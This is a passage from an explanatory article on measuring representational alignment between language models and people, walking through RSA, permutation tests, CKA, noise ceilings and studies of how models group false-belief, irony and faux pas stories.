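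Ties are common because many triplets have no clear answer. In the story comparisons by D K and Hatzel, two annotators agreed on 86% of triplets overall, but on only 73% to 76% when the two options came from two different language models and the anchor from neither. Linhardt and colleagues collected at least 17 human judgements for each word triplet, used the majority choice, and dropped the 16 of 2,555 triplets with tied votes. A vote of 9 to 8 therefore counted as much as a vote of 17 to 0. A researcher can avoid this by keeping the proportion of votes for each option.

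Hidden states almost never produce an exact tie, so a triplet with cosine similarities of 0.801 and 0.800 produces a definite choice, just as one with 0.9 and 0.2 does. Linhardt and colleagues found that the size of the margin correlated only weakly, below 0.4, with how much people agreed with each other, so it is a weak guide to which cases are doubtful.

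## How two distance matrices are compared

A researcher using representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the belief sorter's matrix with the setting sorter's by listing the entries of each matrix, correlating the two lists, and checking whether the correlation could be a coincidence.

### Correlating the entries

Only the entries above the diagonal matter, because the diagonal holds zeros and the lower half repeats the upper half. Four stories leave six entries, in the order AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD. The belief sorter's list is (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1) and the setting sorter's is (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0). Both lists average 2/3, so the Pearson correlation is

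$$r = \frac{\sum_k (a_k - \tfrac{2}{3})(b_k - \tfrac{2}{3})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (a_k - \tfrac{2}{3})^2 \, \sum_k (b_k - \tfrac{2}{3})^2}} = \frac{-2/3}{4/3} = -0.5.$$

Two respondents with perfect quiz scores can therefore have negative alignment.

Pearson's formula assumes that the two sets of distances lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against each other, which there is seldom reason to expect. Judged distances can fill the range from 0 to 1, while the cosine distances between a model's hidden states might all fall between 0.05 and 0.2. Nili and colleagues therefore recommend correlating ranks, so that only the order of the distances counts. Spearman's correlation does this by applying Pearson's formula to the ranks. For lists of zeros and ones, the two correlations are equal.

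### Shuffling the labels

An ordinary significance test assumes that the entries in a distance matrix are independent, but they are not. In a set of 40 stories, each story contributes to 39 of the 780 distances. If people and a model both place a shipwreck story three standard deviations away from all the others, and agree about nothing else, the correlation is about 0.3. With 780 independent entries, the odds against a correlation that high arising by chance would be more than a million billion to one. Yet the two systems have only picked the same odd story, which would happen by chance one time in 40.

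The Mantel test deals with this by shuffling the stories' labels in one matrix, which moves whole rows and columns together. The researcher recomputes the correlation after each of several thousand shuffles and counts how often it is at least as high as the original correlation. In the shipwreck case, about one shuffle in 40 puts the two odd stories back together, so the p-value is near 0.025.

The permutation test cannot reach significance when there are too few items. Four stories can be ordered in 24 ways, and 8 of those orders leave a division into two pairs unchanged, so even two identical matrices that encode this division would get a p-value of one third. Nili and colleagues put the minimum at seven items, and their software requires 20.

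*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to 385 personality scales, such as joyful to miserable. The human matrix came from millions of volunteers' ratings of fictional characters. Two scales counted as similar if the same characters scored high on both. For the other matrix, the language model Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct wrote responses typical of each end of each scale. The researchers then subtracted the average hidden state for one end from the average for the other to get a vector for each scale. Across all 73,920 pairs of scales, the two matrices correlated at 0.765. Shuffled matrices gave correlations around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0037.

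Shuffling rules out coincidence here, but not other explanations for the agreement. Some of it might have come from near-synonyms, which any system that knows English would place together. Geng and colleagues removed the pairs within clusters of near-synonyms, and the correlation fell only to 0.708. Their prompts also named characters whom the volunteers had rated as extreme on the scale in question, which let some of the human data into the model's matrix. On the 220 scales where they could compare the methods, the correlation was 0.775 with names and 0.635, the safer figure, without them.

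### Other measures and what they ignore

RSA has several alternatives, and the methods can give very different results. Suppose two readers compare four stories that combine two beliefs with two settings, and both readers notice belief and setting. The first reader places two stories 6 units apart if only the beliefs differ and 2 units apart if only the settings differ. The second does the reverse. Stories that differ in both respects are $\sqrt{6^2 + 2^2} \approx 6.32$ units apart for both readers. Plotted in two dimensions, each reader's four stories form a 6 by 2 rectangle.

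| Measure | Score for these two readers | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet agreement | 0% | how clear each choice was |
| RSA with Spearman | 0.50 | the size of the gaps between distances |
| RSA with Pearson | −0.38 | relations that are not straight lines |
| Procrustes R² | 0.36 | rotation, position and overall scale |
| Linear CKA | 0.22 | the same, and nearly all of the weaker dimensions |

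Triplet agreement is the share of triplets in which both systems make the same choice. Random choices would agree a third of the time on odd-one-out questions and half the time on anchored ones. The two readers never agree, because one always pairs the stories with matching beliefs and the other always pairs the stories with matching settings.

Spearman's correlation is still positive because both readers put the pairs that differ in both respects furthest apart. The distance for those pairs is 6.32, only slightly more than the next largest distance, 6, but ranking gives that difference the same weight as the gap between 2 and 6. Pearson's correlation uses the actual distances and is negative. The sign of an alignment score from a very small set of stories therefore can't be trusted without looking at the matrices.

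Procrustes analysis works on maps instead of distances. It moves, rotates and uniformly rescales the model's map until the items lie as close as possible to the same items on the human map. The score that Studdiford and colleagues used is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared distances left over after fitting}}{\text{sum of squares of the human map}},$$

where the denominator adds up each item's squared distance from the centre of the human map. With the first reader as the "human", the denominator is 40 and the leftover is 25.6, which gives 0.36. A quarter turn would lay one rectangle exactly over the other, but with the wrong stories at the corners.

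Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts by moving each system's vectors so that their average is zero. It then makes a table of inner products for each system, $K$ and $L$, with an entry for every pair of items, and computes

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that, under certain conditions, linear CKA is equivalent to RSA with a correction for the dependence between entries.

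Inner products weight dimensions by the square of their spread, so a dimension with three times the spread contributes nine times as much to each entry. If a third reader matched the second on setting but ignored belief, the CKA between the two would be 0.99, the Procrustes R² 0.90 and Spearman's correlation 0.87. The CKA would mislead anyone interested in beliefs, because it would be almost perfect even though one of the readers ignores them.

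The choice of measure often matters less in practice. Studdiford and colleagues found that RSA and CKA scores correlated highly with Procrustes R² across their 77 models and 128 everyday objects. Their varied set of objects spreads the comparison over many dimensions, whereas a designed set of belief stories may have only two that matter.

### The noise ceiling

A model that correlates at 0.5 with people might be a poor match or the best achievable, depending on how well people match one another. The noise ceiling is the score a perfect model would be expected to reach, given the inconsistency in the human data.

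Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for the noise ceiling. The upper bound is the mean correlation between each person's matrix and the average of everyone's matrices. It is too high because each person's own matrix is included in that average. The lower bound is calculated the same way, but leaves that person's matrix out of the average. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses both bounds for brain recordings and similarity judgements.

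The term "noise" is slightly misleading, since consistent people who disagree with each other also lower the ceiling. If five of ten respondents always sort the four stories by belief and five by setting, the upper estimate is 0.5 and the lower one 0.33. A model that sorts purely by belief matches half of the group exactly, but it correlates at 1 with them and at −0.5 with the other half, so its average of 0.25 is below both estimates. A model with the pooled matrix averages 0.5, even though that matrix matches none of the respondents. It is therefore worth checking whether people's matrices fall into clusters before averaging them.

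Often each participant sees only some of the items, so nobody has a complete matrix. Researchers then split the participants into two random groups and correlate the groups' matrices. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* with 211 students, who each rated about 32 of 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence was sarcastic. Two sentences counted as similar if they received similar ratings. GPT-4's matrix correlated with the students' at 0.64 in the second of two prompting conditions. The paper gives the human ceiling as 0.95 to 1.00 in one passage and 0.75 to 0.85 in another, so GPT-4 reached about two thirds of the first ceiling and four fifths of the second.

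A model can agree with each half of a group of people better than the halves agree with each other, so agreement between the halves is not a strict upper limit either. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) gives the highest attainable correlation between two matrices as about $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their reliabilities. If the two halves correlate at 0.64, and the model's matrix has no noise ($r_2 = 1$), the model could reach $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$ with either half. This higher correlation would not mean that the model is superhuman.

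Ceilings also matter when comparing accuracy-like scores with alignment scores. Bollepally and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings correlated with the students' at 0.76, while the matrices correlated at 0.64. For the smaller Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.69 and 0.49. They take this as a sign that similar outputs can come from differently organised representations. But the rating scores average over a whole category of sentences, which cancels much of the noise, while the matrices depend on individual sentences. This alone could explain part of the drop, so each score needs its own ceiling. In the personality study, by contrast, random halves of the volunteers produced matrices that correlated at 0.998, so human noise explains essentially none of the gap between 0.765 and 1.

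### Asking what organises a matrix

A low score establishes that a model groups stories differently from people, but not how it groups them. To find out, a researcher can build reference matrices from hypotheses. One matrix, $B$, has a 0 for two stories whose characters are alike in what they believe and a 1 otherwise. Another, $S$, records surface differences, either as a 0 or 1 for setting or as a graded measure such as the share of words that two stories don't have in common. The researcher then regresses the observed distances on both:

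$$D_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_S S_{ij} + \beta_B B_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

For the pooled matrix of the divided group, both coefficients are 0.5, as expected. Squaring is better for distances on a map, because squared distances add across independent dimensions. The first reader's squared distances are 36, 4 and 40, which give coefficients of exactly 36 for belief and 4 for setting.

Correlating the observed matrix with $B$ alone can be misleading. If 16 of 20 kitchen stories involve a false belief but only 4 of 20 office stories do, the matrix of a respondent who sorts purely by setting will correlate with $B$ at 0.34. The regression attributes this correlation to setting instead. It cannot separate the two features if all the kitchen stories and none of the office stories involve a false belief, because the two reference matrices are then identical. The story set therefore has to be designed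 with both kinds of story in each setting.

Neuroscientists use a similar method to separate competing explanations of brain activity. *Natural scenes reveal diverse representations of 2D and 3D body pose* removes the effect of control matrices before correlating the matrix of interest with brain recordings from eight people. *COMPASS 2.0* applies the idea to wording by removing the similarity that the text of its test items alone would predict.

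$\beta_B$ can include the effects of surface features that the researcher leaves out of $S$. For example, someone usually leaves the room in a false-belief story, so a model that groups stories by words for leaving will appear to group them by belief unless $S$ includes those words.

Nili and colleagues warn that shuffling labels can test whether a reference matrix is related to the data, but not whether belief explains more than setting, because it simulates the case where neither explains anything. For that comparison, they suggest resampling the stories or testing the difference across participants. They also found that Spearman's correlation can favour a crude all-or-nothing reference matrix over the true, more detailed one. Kendall's $\tau_A$ avoids this problem. It is the share of all pairs of distances that both matrices put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite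 orders. Ties count toward neither share.

### Agreement near and far

All the scores so far mix close pairs with distant ones. Wu and Khosla (2026) separate them in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. They compared 16 open models, from BERT (2018) to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using hidden states from the second-to-last layer averaged over each sentence.

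Their neighbourhood-weighted RSA ranks all distances once and then computes a weighted correlation,

$$\frac{\sum w_{ij}\,\tilde{u}_{ij}\,\tilde{v}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum w_{ij}\,\tilde{u}_{ij}^2 \; \sum w_{ij}\,\tilde{v}_{ij}^2}},$$

where $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{v}$ are the two models' ranks minus their weighted averages. In the simpler version, a pair gets weight 1 if either sentence is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in either model, and 0 otherwise. With every pair included, the formula becomes ordinary RSA.

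On 10,000 sentences from the web, the models' overall score was about 0.53. The score was about 0.10 with the 50 nearest neighbours and 0.31 with the nearest 2,000. The opposite pattern is also possible under the definition, as Wu and Khosla showed with artificial data in which neighbourhoods matched perfectly but the overall score was 0.14.

Zero is the wrong baseline for the figure of 0.10, because the rule includes pairs that are close in one model even if they are far apart in the other, and such pairs lower the correlation. A simple calculation gives a score near −0.6 in small neighbourhoods for two models with unrelated distances. Wu and Khosla also tried weights that decrease gradually with distance in both models, which do not have this bias, and again found lower agreement among close pairs. That finding is therefore fairly secure, but "0.10 against 0.53" understates how much the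 models share locally.

"Close" here means close in the models' own spaces. When Wu and Khosla instead used groups of 50 sentences with the same meaning but different wording, agreement within a group averaged 0.50, about the same as the 0.48 across unrelated sentences. Agreement was much lower, at 0.33, only within groups of sentences that shared a grammatical form but differed in content.

Their other method, counterfactual RSA, tests which properties of the text the agreement depends on. It keeps model A's ordinary matrix but replaces model B's with the distances between each original sentence $x_i$ and an altered version $g(x_j)$ of each other sentence:

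$$D^{B,g}_{ij} = d\big(f_B(x_i),\, f_B(g(x_j))\big), \qquad i \neq j.$$

The correlation drops if the alteration changes something the shared structure depends on. Changes of logical scope, such as turning a sentence about nobody riding a bicycle into one about a person riding it, cut agreement from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom, changing the syntactic structure, or reversing the order of two sentences made hardly any difference. The gap for logical scope was the largest at every layer and grew through the middle of the network. In a separate test, paraphrasing lowered agreement only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the word order lowered it to 0.22.

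These results don't establish that the models track negation but not roles, because negating a sentence usually changes a word, whereas "the president advised the doctor" and its reverse contain exactly the same words. Wu and Khosla acknowledge that their alterations may change several properties at once. The method also leaves out the diagonal, which holds the distance between each sentence and its own altered version. A model could reliably register every swap of roles, but if each swap moved the sentence only a little, its distances to 749 other sentences would barely change.

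Agreement between models also does not guarantee shared understanding. The 16 models still had an agreement score of 0.31 on shuffled lists of invented words. The study did not include people, so even its highest score could occur if all the models differed from people in the same way. Its largest models have about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models.

### Stories that differ only in a belief

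The two Maxi stories have the same kitchen, mother and bar of chocolate, and most of the same words. In nearly any model they will be close neighbours, which is where Wu and Khosla found the least agreement and where an overall score has the least information. If 40 stories form 20 such matched pairs, only 20 of the 780 distances isolate the effect of belief. Suppose a model and a group of people agree exactly on the other 760 distances, but for the 20 matched pairs, people's distances are one standard deviation above average and the model's are two below. The correlation across all 780 distances would still be 0.89.

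A researcher interested in belief should therefore report the matched pairs separately and collect extra judgements on them to make those 20 distances reliable. It also helps to include pairs with an equally small change of wording that doesn't change what any character believes, such as a different cupboard colour. If those pairs are just as far apart in the model as the belief pairs, the model gives belief no special weight. To test for grouping by belief across the whole set, the researcher can swap the true-belief and false-belief labels within randomly chosen pairs instead of shuffling the labels across all 40 stories. This keeps the settings matched, and 20 pairs allow about a million combinations of swaps.

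## How language models group stories about beliefs, irony and faux pas

A gap between accuracy and grouping can exist only if a model answers the questions well. Models have answered questions about simple false-belief stories well since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Kosinski (2024), who had an assistant write forty new false-belief tasks so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In a wider comparison by Strachan and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 matched people on false belief and did better than them on irony.

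In Strachan and colleagues' tests with faux pas stories, GPT-4 often failed to say that the speaker had not known the hurtful fact, while Llama 2, an older model from Meta, did better than people. Further tests showed that Llama 2 tended to answer that the speaker did not know even when the story suggested that she did, and this answer was correct for all the original stories. GPT-4 had been unwilling to commit to an answer, and it did well when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know.

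Models are also better at inferring what a character knows than at using that inference to predict or judge what the character does, as *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports. For example, a model might say that Maxi didn't see the chocolate being moved, but still predict that he will look for it in the green cupboard, where it is now.

### Irony is harder than belief

Guo, Sun and Guan (2026), in *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 300 Chinese-speaking adults. The newest models were GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both from August 2025. The researchers adapted ten short stories from earlier psychological work and wrote each in 14 versions. In a typical story, Amy and Cathy sing off key in an opera, some of the audience chuckle, and afterwards Amy tells Cathy that they gave a superb performance. Respondents judged whether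 the remark was ironic and answered four questions about the characters' minds.

| Question | People correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Does the speaker think the situation is good? | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Does she want the listener to think so? | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| Will the listener think so? | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| Does the speaker expect the listener to think so? | 76.0% | 84.1% |

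The models did better on every question except the one about irony itself, and there the trouble was mostly where they drew the line. Guo and colleagues measured this with two quantities from signal detection theory,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $H$ is the share of ironic remarks that a respondent calls ironic, $F$ is the share of other remarks that the respondent also calls ironic, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better separation of the two kinds of remark. A lower $c$ means a greater readiness to call anything ironic.

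People had a $d'$ of 1.42 and a $c$ of −0.41, which corresponds to calling 87% of the ironic remarks ironic and 38% of the others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro separated the two kinds better than people did, with a $d'$ of 2.07. But the models' values of $c$ lay between −1.65 and −1.33, and anywhere in that range Gemini would have called over 99% of the ironic remarks ironic, along with 62% to 73% of the others.

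In the opera story, the models' average irony rating was already 0.38 out of 1 when the show went smoothly and the audience clapped politely. It was at least 0.93 once Cathy went off key in a single solo, higher than the 0.85 people gave to a show that ended in booing. Letting DeepSeek-V3.1 reason step by step before answering made little difference to this pattern.

People disagreed with the answer key for irony a quarter of the time, so the key may be unreliable. The belief result is more solid. Models can report what a speaker believes at least as reliably as the people in this study, so if models group stories about beliefs oddly, it is probably not because they misreport those beliefs.

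### The triplet study

*Representation-alignment in Theory-of-Mind tasks across Language Models and Agents*, by Rohini Elora Das and three colleagues, examines how models group false-belief, irony and faux pas stories. The researchers used triplets at belief orders zero, one and two. The models included Meta's LLaMA and DeepSeek R1, which was trained to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

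Das and colleagues report that the models answered individual questions correctly but clustered the stories by textual similarity instead of by belief. The mismatch appeared at all three orders, and R1's reasoning did not reliably reduce it. They conclude that a fundamental gap separates human and AI cognition.

The abstract contains no numbers to support this, such as the story count or the accuracy and alignment scores. It also doesn't specify whether people made triplet choices or category labels were used instead, or whether the models' distances came from prompts or hidden states.

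The missing scores matter because "fail" could mean that models group stories by wording or that they choose at random. Suppose a triplet contains the story of the absent Maxi, a story about someone who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the same story with a transparent bag. The first two involve a false belief, while the last two share nearly all their words. A model that chose at random would group the false-belief stories together a third of the time, while one that sorted by wording would never do so. Only a score well below a third would support the claim that models cluster by surface similarity. A score near a third would suggest that their choices follow no clear rule.

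If a study compared the models with a psychologist's labels instead of people's judgments, a low score would mean that the models group the stories differently from the psychologist. People might do so too, especially if nobody tells them to pay attention to beliefs.

The source of the distances matters most for the result about reasoning. R1 writes its reasoning after reading the story, so the reasoning cannot change the hidden states for the story's tokens or any distances computed from them. The lack of improvement was therefore guaranteed if Das and colleagues used those hidden states, but it is a real finding if they used prompted choices.

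The abstract also contrasts "structured reasoning models" such as R1 with "token-based models" such as LLaMA, but both produce text one token at a time. They differ in that R1 was trained to reason before answering, and they may also differ in size and training data. DeepSeek also released smaller versions of R1 built on Llama models, and the abstract does not identify which version was used. A cleaner test would compare one model with its reasoning switched on and off, as Guo and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V3.1.

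### What would count as grouping by belief

There is no single obvious way to group the three kinds of story by belief. One set might include the absent Maxi, a guest who insults her host's new curtains, and a woman who walks in from a downpour and praises the weather. A reader who attends to ignorance would pick the weather story as the odd one out, because Maxi and the guest each lack a piece of information and the woman does not. A reader who attends to what is said would pick Maxi, because the other two stories involve a remark. Someone who goes by the names of the tests would see one false-belief story, one faux pas story and one irony story, and would have no reason to exclude any of them.

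Second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what someone else believes, complicate this further. In the version where Maxi secretly watches through the window, he knows where the chocolate is, but his mother thinks he doesn't. Sorting stories by Maxi's belief groups this one with the version where he stays in the kitchen, while sorting them by whether anyone is mistaken groups it with the version where he is away. A model that follows one rule perfectly could therefore score badly against the other.

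The order-zero question concerns only where the chocolate is, so it is hard to see what a belief-based grouping would be. A mismatch at that order could reflect a general tendency to group by text, or a reference grouping that was the same at every order, rather than anything about theory of mind.

Even false-belief tests differ a good deal from one another in surface features. *CogToM* (2026), a benchmark modelled on human psychological tests, has separate tasks for false beliefs about where something is and about what a container holds. It also includes longer, more natural stories about second-order beliefs. If each test in a story set has its own template, a story's wording is tied to the kind of belief it involves, just as its setting would be if only the kitchen stories involved false beliefs. It is unclear from the abstract whether Das and colleagues avoided this.

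Re-Align's *ICLR 2025 Workshop on Representational Alignment* (2025) invited short papers of up to five pages and long ones of up to ten, including late-breaking and ongoing work. Its programme committee reviewed the paper, but the format suits early results. The longer version of the abstract also proposes the method as a basis for monitoring early dementia through everyday phone use, but it doesn't mention the evidence from patients that this would require.

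### Story similarity when the instructions ask for plot

The competition described by Hatzel and colleagues gives much stronger evidence on whether models can judge stories by more than their wording. Its anchored triplets used Wikipedia plot summaries of four to eight sentences. The organisers let annotators decide how much weight to give events, outcomes and theme.

Twelve experienced annotators worked on 1,237 triplets. The first two to judge a triplet agreed 67% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.33. The organisers estimated from the pattern of agreement that a single annotator matched the hypothetical true answer 78% of the time. The best system also scored 78%, and a majority vote among the top twenty systems scored 79.25%.

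The organisers deliberately chose hard cases, keeping only triplets on which two commercial language models disagreed. In a pilot without this filter, models did very well, scoring only slightly below the annotators. The scores on the filtered triplets therefore understate how often models and people agree about stories in general.

Choosing the story that shared more words with the anchor scored 56%, while GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 67% with a plain prompt. Word overlap was bound to be a weak cue because the organisers selected the stories with a measure that partly subtracted ordinary sentence similarity. Still, a model that grouped stories only by shared words could not have reached 67%, let alone 78%. Models are therefore not generally limited to surface similarity, however they handle belief stories.

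This does not refute Das and colleagues, because the competition's systems had instructions or training aimed at plot, and many of the best ones combined several answers or extracted the events first. The systems' results show what models can do when asked for a particular kind of similarity. Plot also differs from belief, since two summaries can share a theme and an outcome even though a different character in each doesn't know what is happening.

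Explicit reasoning had mixed effects here too. One team reported that step-by-step prompting greatly improved its results, another found it about as good as a different method but far more expensive, and a third found that longer reasoning made its system worse. These results would fit well with Das and colleagues' claim that reasoning gives no reliable gain, although they come from different models on a different task.

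Surface similarity may distract people as well. In an early sample of 59 triplets, annotators agreed on 68% when the selection strongly discouraged surface resemblance and on 52% when it allowed more. The sample is small, and the main data could not confirm the trend because they used only strict settings. Still, a human reference group may share the habit that the researcher is testing for in the model.

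The annotators also ticked which aspects influenced each choice. They ticked theme 99% of the time, events 70% and outcomes 42%. They agreed moderately about the choices, but their agreement about the reasons was close to chance, with alphas between 0.05 and 0.11. This is partly because they ticked theme almost every time, which left little room for agreement beyond chance. The choices alone are therefore weak evidence of the concept behind them, in people or in models.

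### Irony and lies

The irony experiment also produced a result about grouping. A liar, unlike an ironic speaker, hopes the listener will not notice that she does not believe what she says. In one version of the opera story, Amy lies to avoid blame, telling the strict director that the performance was superb. A respondent who groups remarks by the speaker's intention should not count this one as irony.

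Guo and colleagues found that ratings from both people and models reflected the change of intention. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of whether Amy wanted to give a good impression rose from 0.25 to 0.75 for people and from 0.14 to 0.91 for models. People adjusted their irony judgements to match, and their odds of calling the remark ironic fell to about a ninth of the earlier value. The models' odds fell only to a little under half. Since the models' irony ratings started at around 0.94, their irony rating for a plain lie was still roughly 0.87.

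In another version, Amy says the same words to Bob, who missed the show and cannot tell that she means the opposite. This change made people less inclined to interpret her words as ironic, but it hardly affected the models' answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that models identify irony by a clash between the words and the situation. They call the models' failure to use the speaker's intention "intent-irony decoupling".

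This is the closest published parallel to the reader in the first section who noticed what Maxi knew but sorted the stories by room. The models' responses reflected the lie more strongly than people's did, but the models still classed it with irony. Typography alone does not explain this, since quotation marks around "superb" raised people's irony ratings more than the models', although mainly because the models' ratings were already near the top of the scale.

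The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Ten models and ten stories give 100 answers per version, so an estimate this near the top of the scale depends on a handful of answers. The lie version also shares most of its text with the ironic version, so a general tendency to group stories by surface similarity would produce the same result as a rule about clashes. Distinguishing these explanations would require lies and ironic remarks in unrelated settings.

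Results were similar for sarcastic sentences presented without a story. In the study by Bollepally and colleagues, students and models rated sentences of six kinds, including plain, emotional and sarcastic ones. The sarcastic sentence "I love your shirt, for now" was paired with an altered version, "I love your shirt". The researchers compared distance matrices separately for each kind. GPT-4's correlations with the students ranged from about .50 to .85 and were highest for plain and emotional sentences. For sarcastic sentences, the small Llama-3.2-3B showed essentially no alignment, with a correlation of .007.

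Alignment tended to be lower for figurative language, even though the models were asked directly about sarcasm in one of the set questions and did not have to discover that it was relevant, as they would with an open triplet question. But a correlation within the sarcastic sentences depends only on how those sentences differ from one another, so a model could separate sarcasm from sincerity perfectly and still have a correlation of zero.

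### Beliefs and outdated timetables

Besides grouping stories by surface features or by belief, a model could group them by whether they contain an outdated representation of any kind. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), a study of how models handle minds and implied meaning, includes control stories of a kind that psychologists have long used alongside false-belief tests. In one, a transit agency moves a bus to a later time, but the printed timetables still show the old one. Like Maxi's belief, the timetable is out of date, but nobody in the story needs to believe anything.

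In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on matched prompts about beliefs and photographs. Some of the model's attention heads (components that move information between tokens) tracked whether an earlier representation still matched the world. These heads influenced the answer in both kinds of prompt, even though questions about a photograph don't require taking anyone's perspective.

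If this property also organised the model's hidden states as a whole, the story with the absent Maxi would sit near the one with the outdated timetable and farther from the one in which Maxi watches the move. In a triplet study with no photograph or timetable stories, this would look like grouping by belief. With such stories included, the model's groupings would differ from those of people who separate stories about beliefs from stories about photographs and timetables, although the difference would have nothing to do with wording. Sahin's work is an undergraduate thesis on one model, and components that influence an answer do not necessarily dominate the distances between stories. Still, the work justifies adding a few outdated-timetable stories to the story set and a third reference matrix to the regression.

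### Where agreement is high

Alignment can be high for judgements about people. Geng and colleagues used hidden states to find their correlation of 0.765 for 385 personality traits. The two main dimensions of the model's trait vectors were social warmth and intellectual competence, which psychologists had already found in people's impressions of one another. The researchers also applied the vectors to quoted dialogue from 256 characters not used to build them, and the resulting personality profiles agreed with the volunteers' ratings.

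The method probably explains part of the contrast with belief stories. For each end of a trait scale, the model could write up to 150 responses across ten scenarios. Averaging them removes much of what is specific to any one scenario, and subtracting the average for the opposite end removes more. The vector for a single Maxi story still reflects details such as the kitchen, the cupboards and the chocolate. To treat beliefs the same way, a researcher could average hidden states over false-belief stories in many settings and subtract the average for their true-belief partners. This would show how kinds of belief relate to one another, but not how the model groups individual stories.

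Trait words such as "brave" and "timid" have a settled relation in the language and often appear together in training data. Maxi's belief, however, depends on who was in the kitchen at the time, and a model has to infer such beliefs separately for each story. High alignment on traits is therefore weak evidence of alignment on beliefs.

Research on mind perception studies which mental capacities people attribute to different beings. The preprint *Machine Theory of Mind and How Large Language Models Mimic Human Mind* reports 185,120 model judgements, covering 16 agents and 65 capacities with 178 repetitions. The models' answers reproduced the main structure found in human research, but the models separated the capacities less sharply than people do. Under broader questioning, they also drew some boundaries differently, for instance around emotional and moral capacities.

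The preprint infers structure from answers, so its "representational divergence" refers to judged distances. The two differences it describes, compression and redrawn boundaries, would affect an alignment score differently. If every distance in a model were half the human distance, the correlation would still be exactly 1, and RSA would not detect the compression. Redrawn boundaries would lower the score because they change which capacities are close together.

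Bollepally and colleagues report the opposite of compression, with sentences closer together for people (an average distance of 11.17) than for any of the models. They interpret this as tighter semantic organisation in people. A simpler explanation is that about 28 students rated each sentence, and averaging their ratings removes individual quirks that would otherwise add to the distances. Ratings from a model that answers each question once are not smoothed in this way. A fair comparison of spread would average the same number of answers for people and models.

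## Why correct answers do not determine internal distances

A very small model might store each of the four Maxi and office stories as two numbers. The first is 3 for a Maxi story and −3 for an office story. The second is 1 if the owner's belief is false and −1 if it is true.

| Story | Setting | Belief | Belief after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (kitchen, false) | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| B (kitchen, true) | 3 | −1 | −9 |
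| C (office, false) | −3 | 1 | 9 |
| D (office, true) | −3 | −1 | −9 |

The model's output stage uses only the second number to answer belief questions, so every answer is correct. Yet belief accounts for only 10% of the variance in these hidden states, since 1² is a tenth of 3² + 1². Story A is 2 units from B, which shares its kitchen, and 6 units from C, which shares its false belief. Each story is closest to the one with the same setting.

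If we multiply every belief number by 9 and divide its weight in the output stage by 9, the two changes cancel, so the model gives the same answers with the same confidence. But A is now 18 units from B and still 6 from C, and each story's nearest neighbour is the one with the same belief. Belief's share of the variance has risen from 10% to 90%. Apart from scale, the original and rescaled versions have the same distances as the two readers with the 6 by 2 rectangles, who disagreed on every triplet.

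Each answer depends only on the stored number multiplied by its weight, so no question about the stories could reveal which version of the model is answering. The distances do not determine the answers either, since reversing the sign of the weight makes every belief answer wrong without changing any distance.

### The same freedom in a linear network

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how far this freedom extends in a two-layer linear network, which is about the simplest network that has a hidden layer. A matrix of input weights $W_1$ turns an input $x$ into a hidden state $h = W_1x$, and a matrix of readout weights $W_2$ turns the hidden state into the output $W_2W_1x$. Take any invertible matrix $Q$, meaning one whose effect another matrix $Q^{-1}$ can undo, and make the changes

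$$W_1 \to QW_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2Q^{-1}.$$

The output becomes $W_2Q^{-1}QW_1x = W_2W_1x$, exactly as before. If the columns of $X$ are the inputs for all the stories, the inner products between their hidden states form the similarity matrix

$$X^\top W_1^\top W_1 X \;\to\; X^\top W_1^\top Q^\top Q\, W_1 X.$$

This matrix of inner products stays the same only if $Q^\top Q$ is the identity, in which case $Q$ rotates or reflects the hidden states. In the two-number example, $Q$ multiplies the second number by 9, so $Q^\top Q$ multiplies it by 81. Distances are computed from inner products, so they change too.

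The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need. If every question is about beliefs, the colour of the cupboard doesn't matter, but $W_1$ may pass it on anyway as long as $W_2$ removes it. The task then places almost no limit on how much the colour contributes to the distances. Braun and colleagues illustrated this with a task in which a network had to list the categories (alive, a plant, a vegetable and so on) for each of 16 items, such as a pea. They found weights that solved the task while the hidden states of the 16 items together formed a picture of an elephant.

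### Four classes of solution

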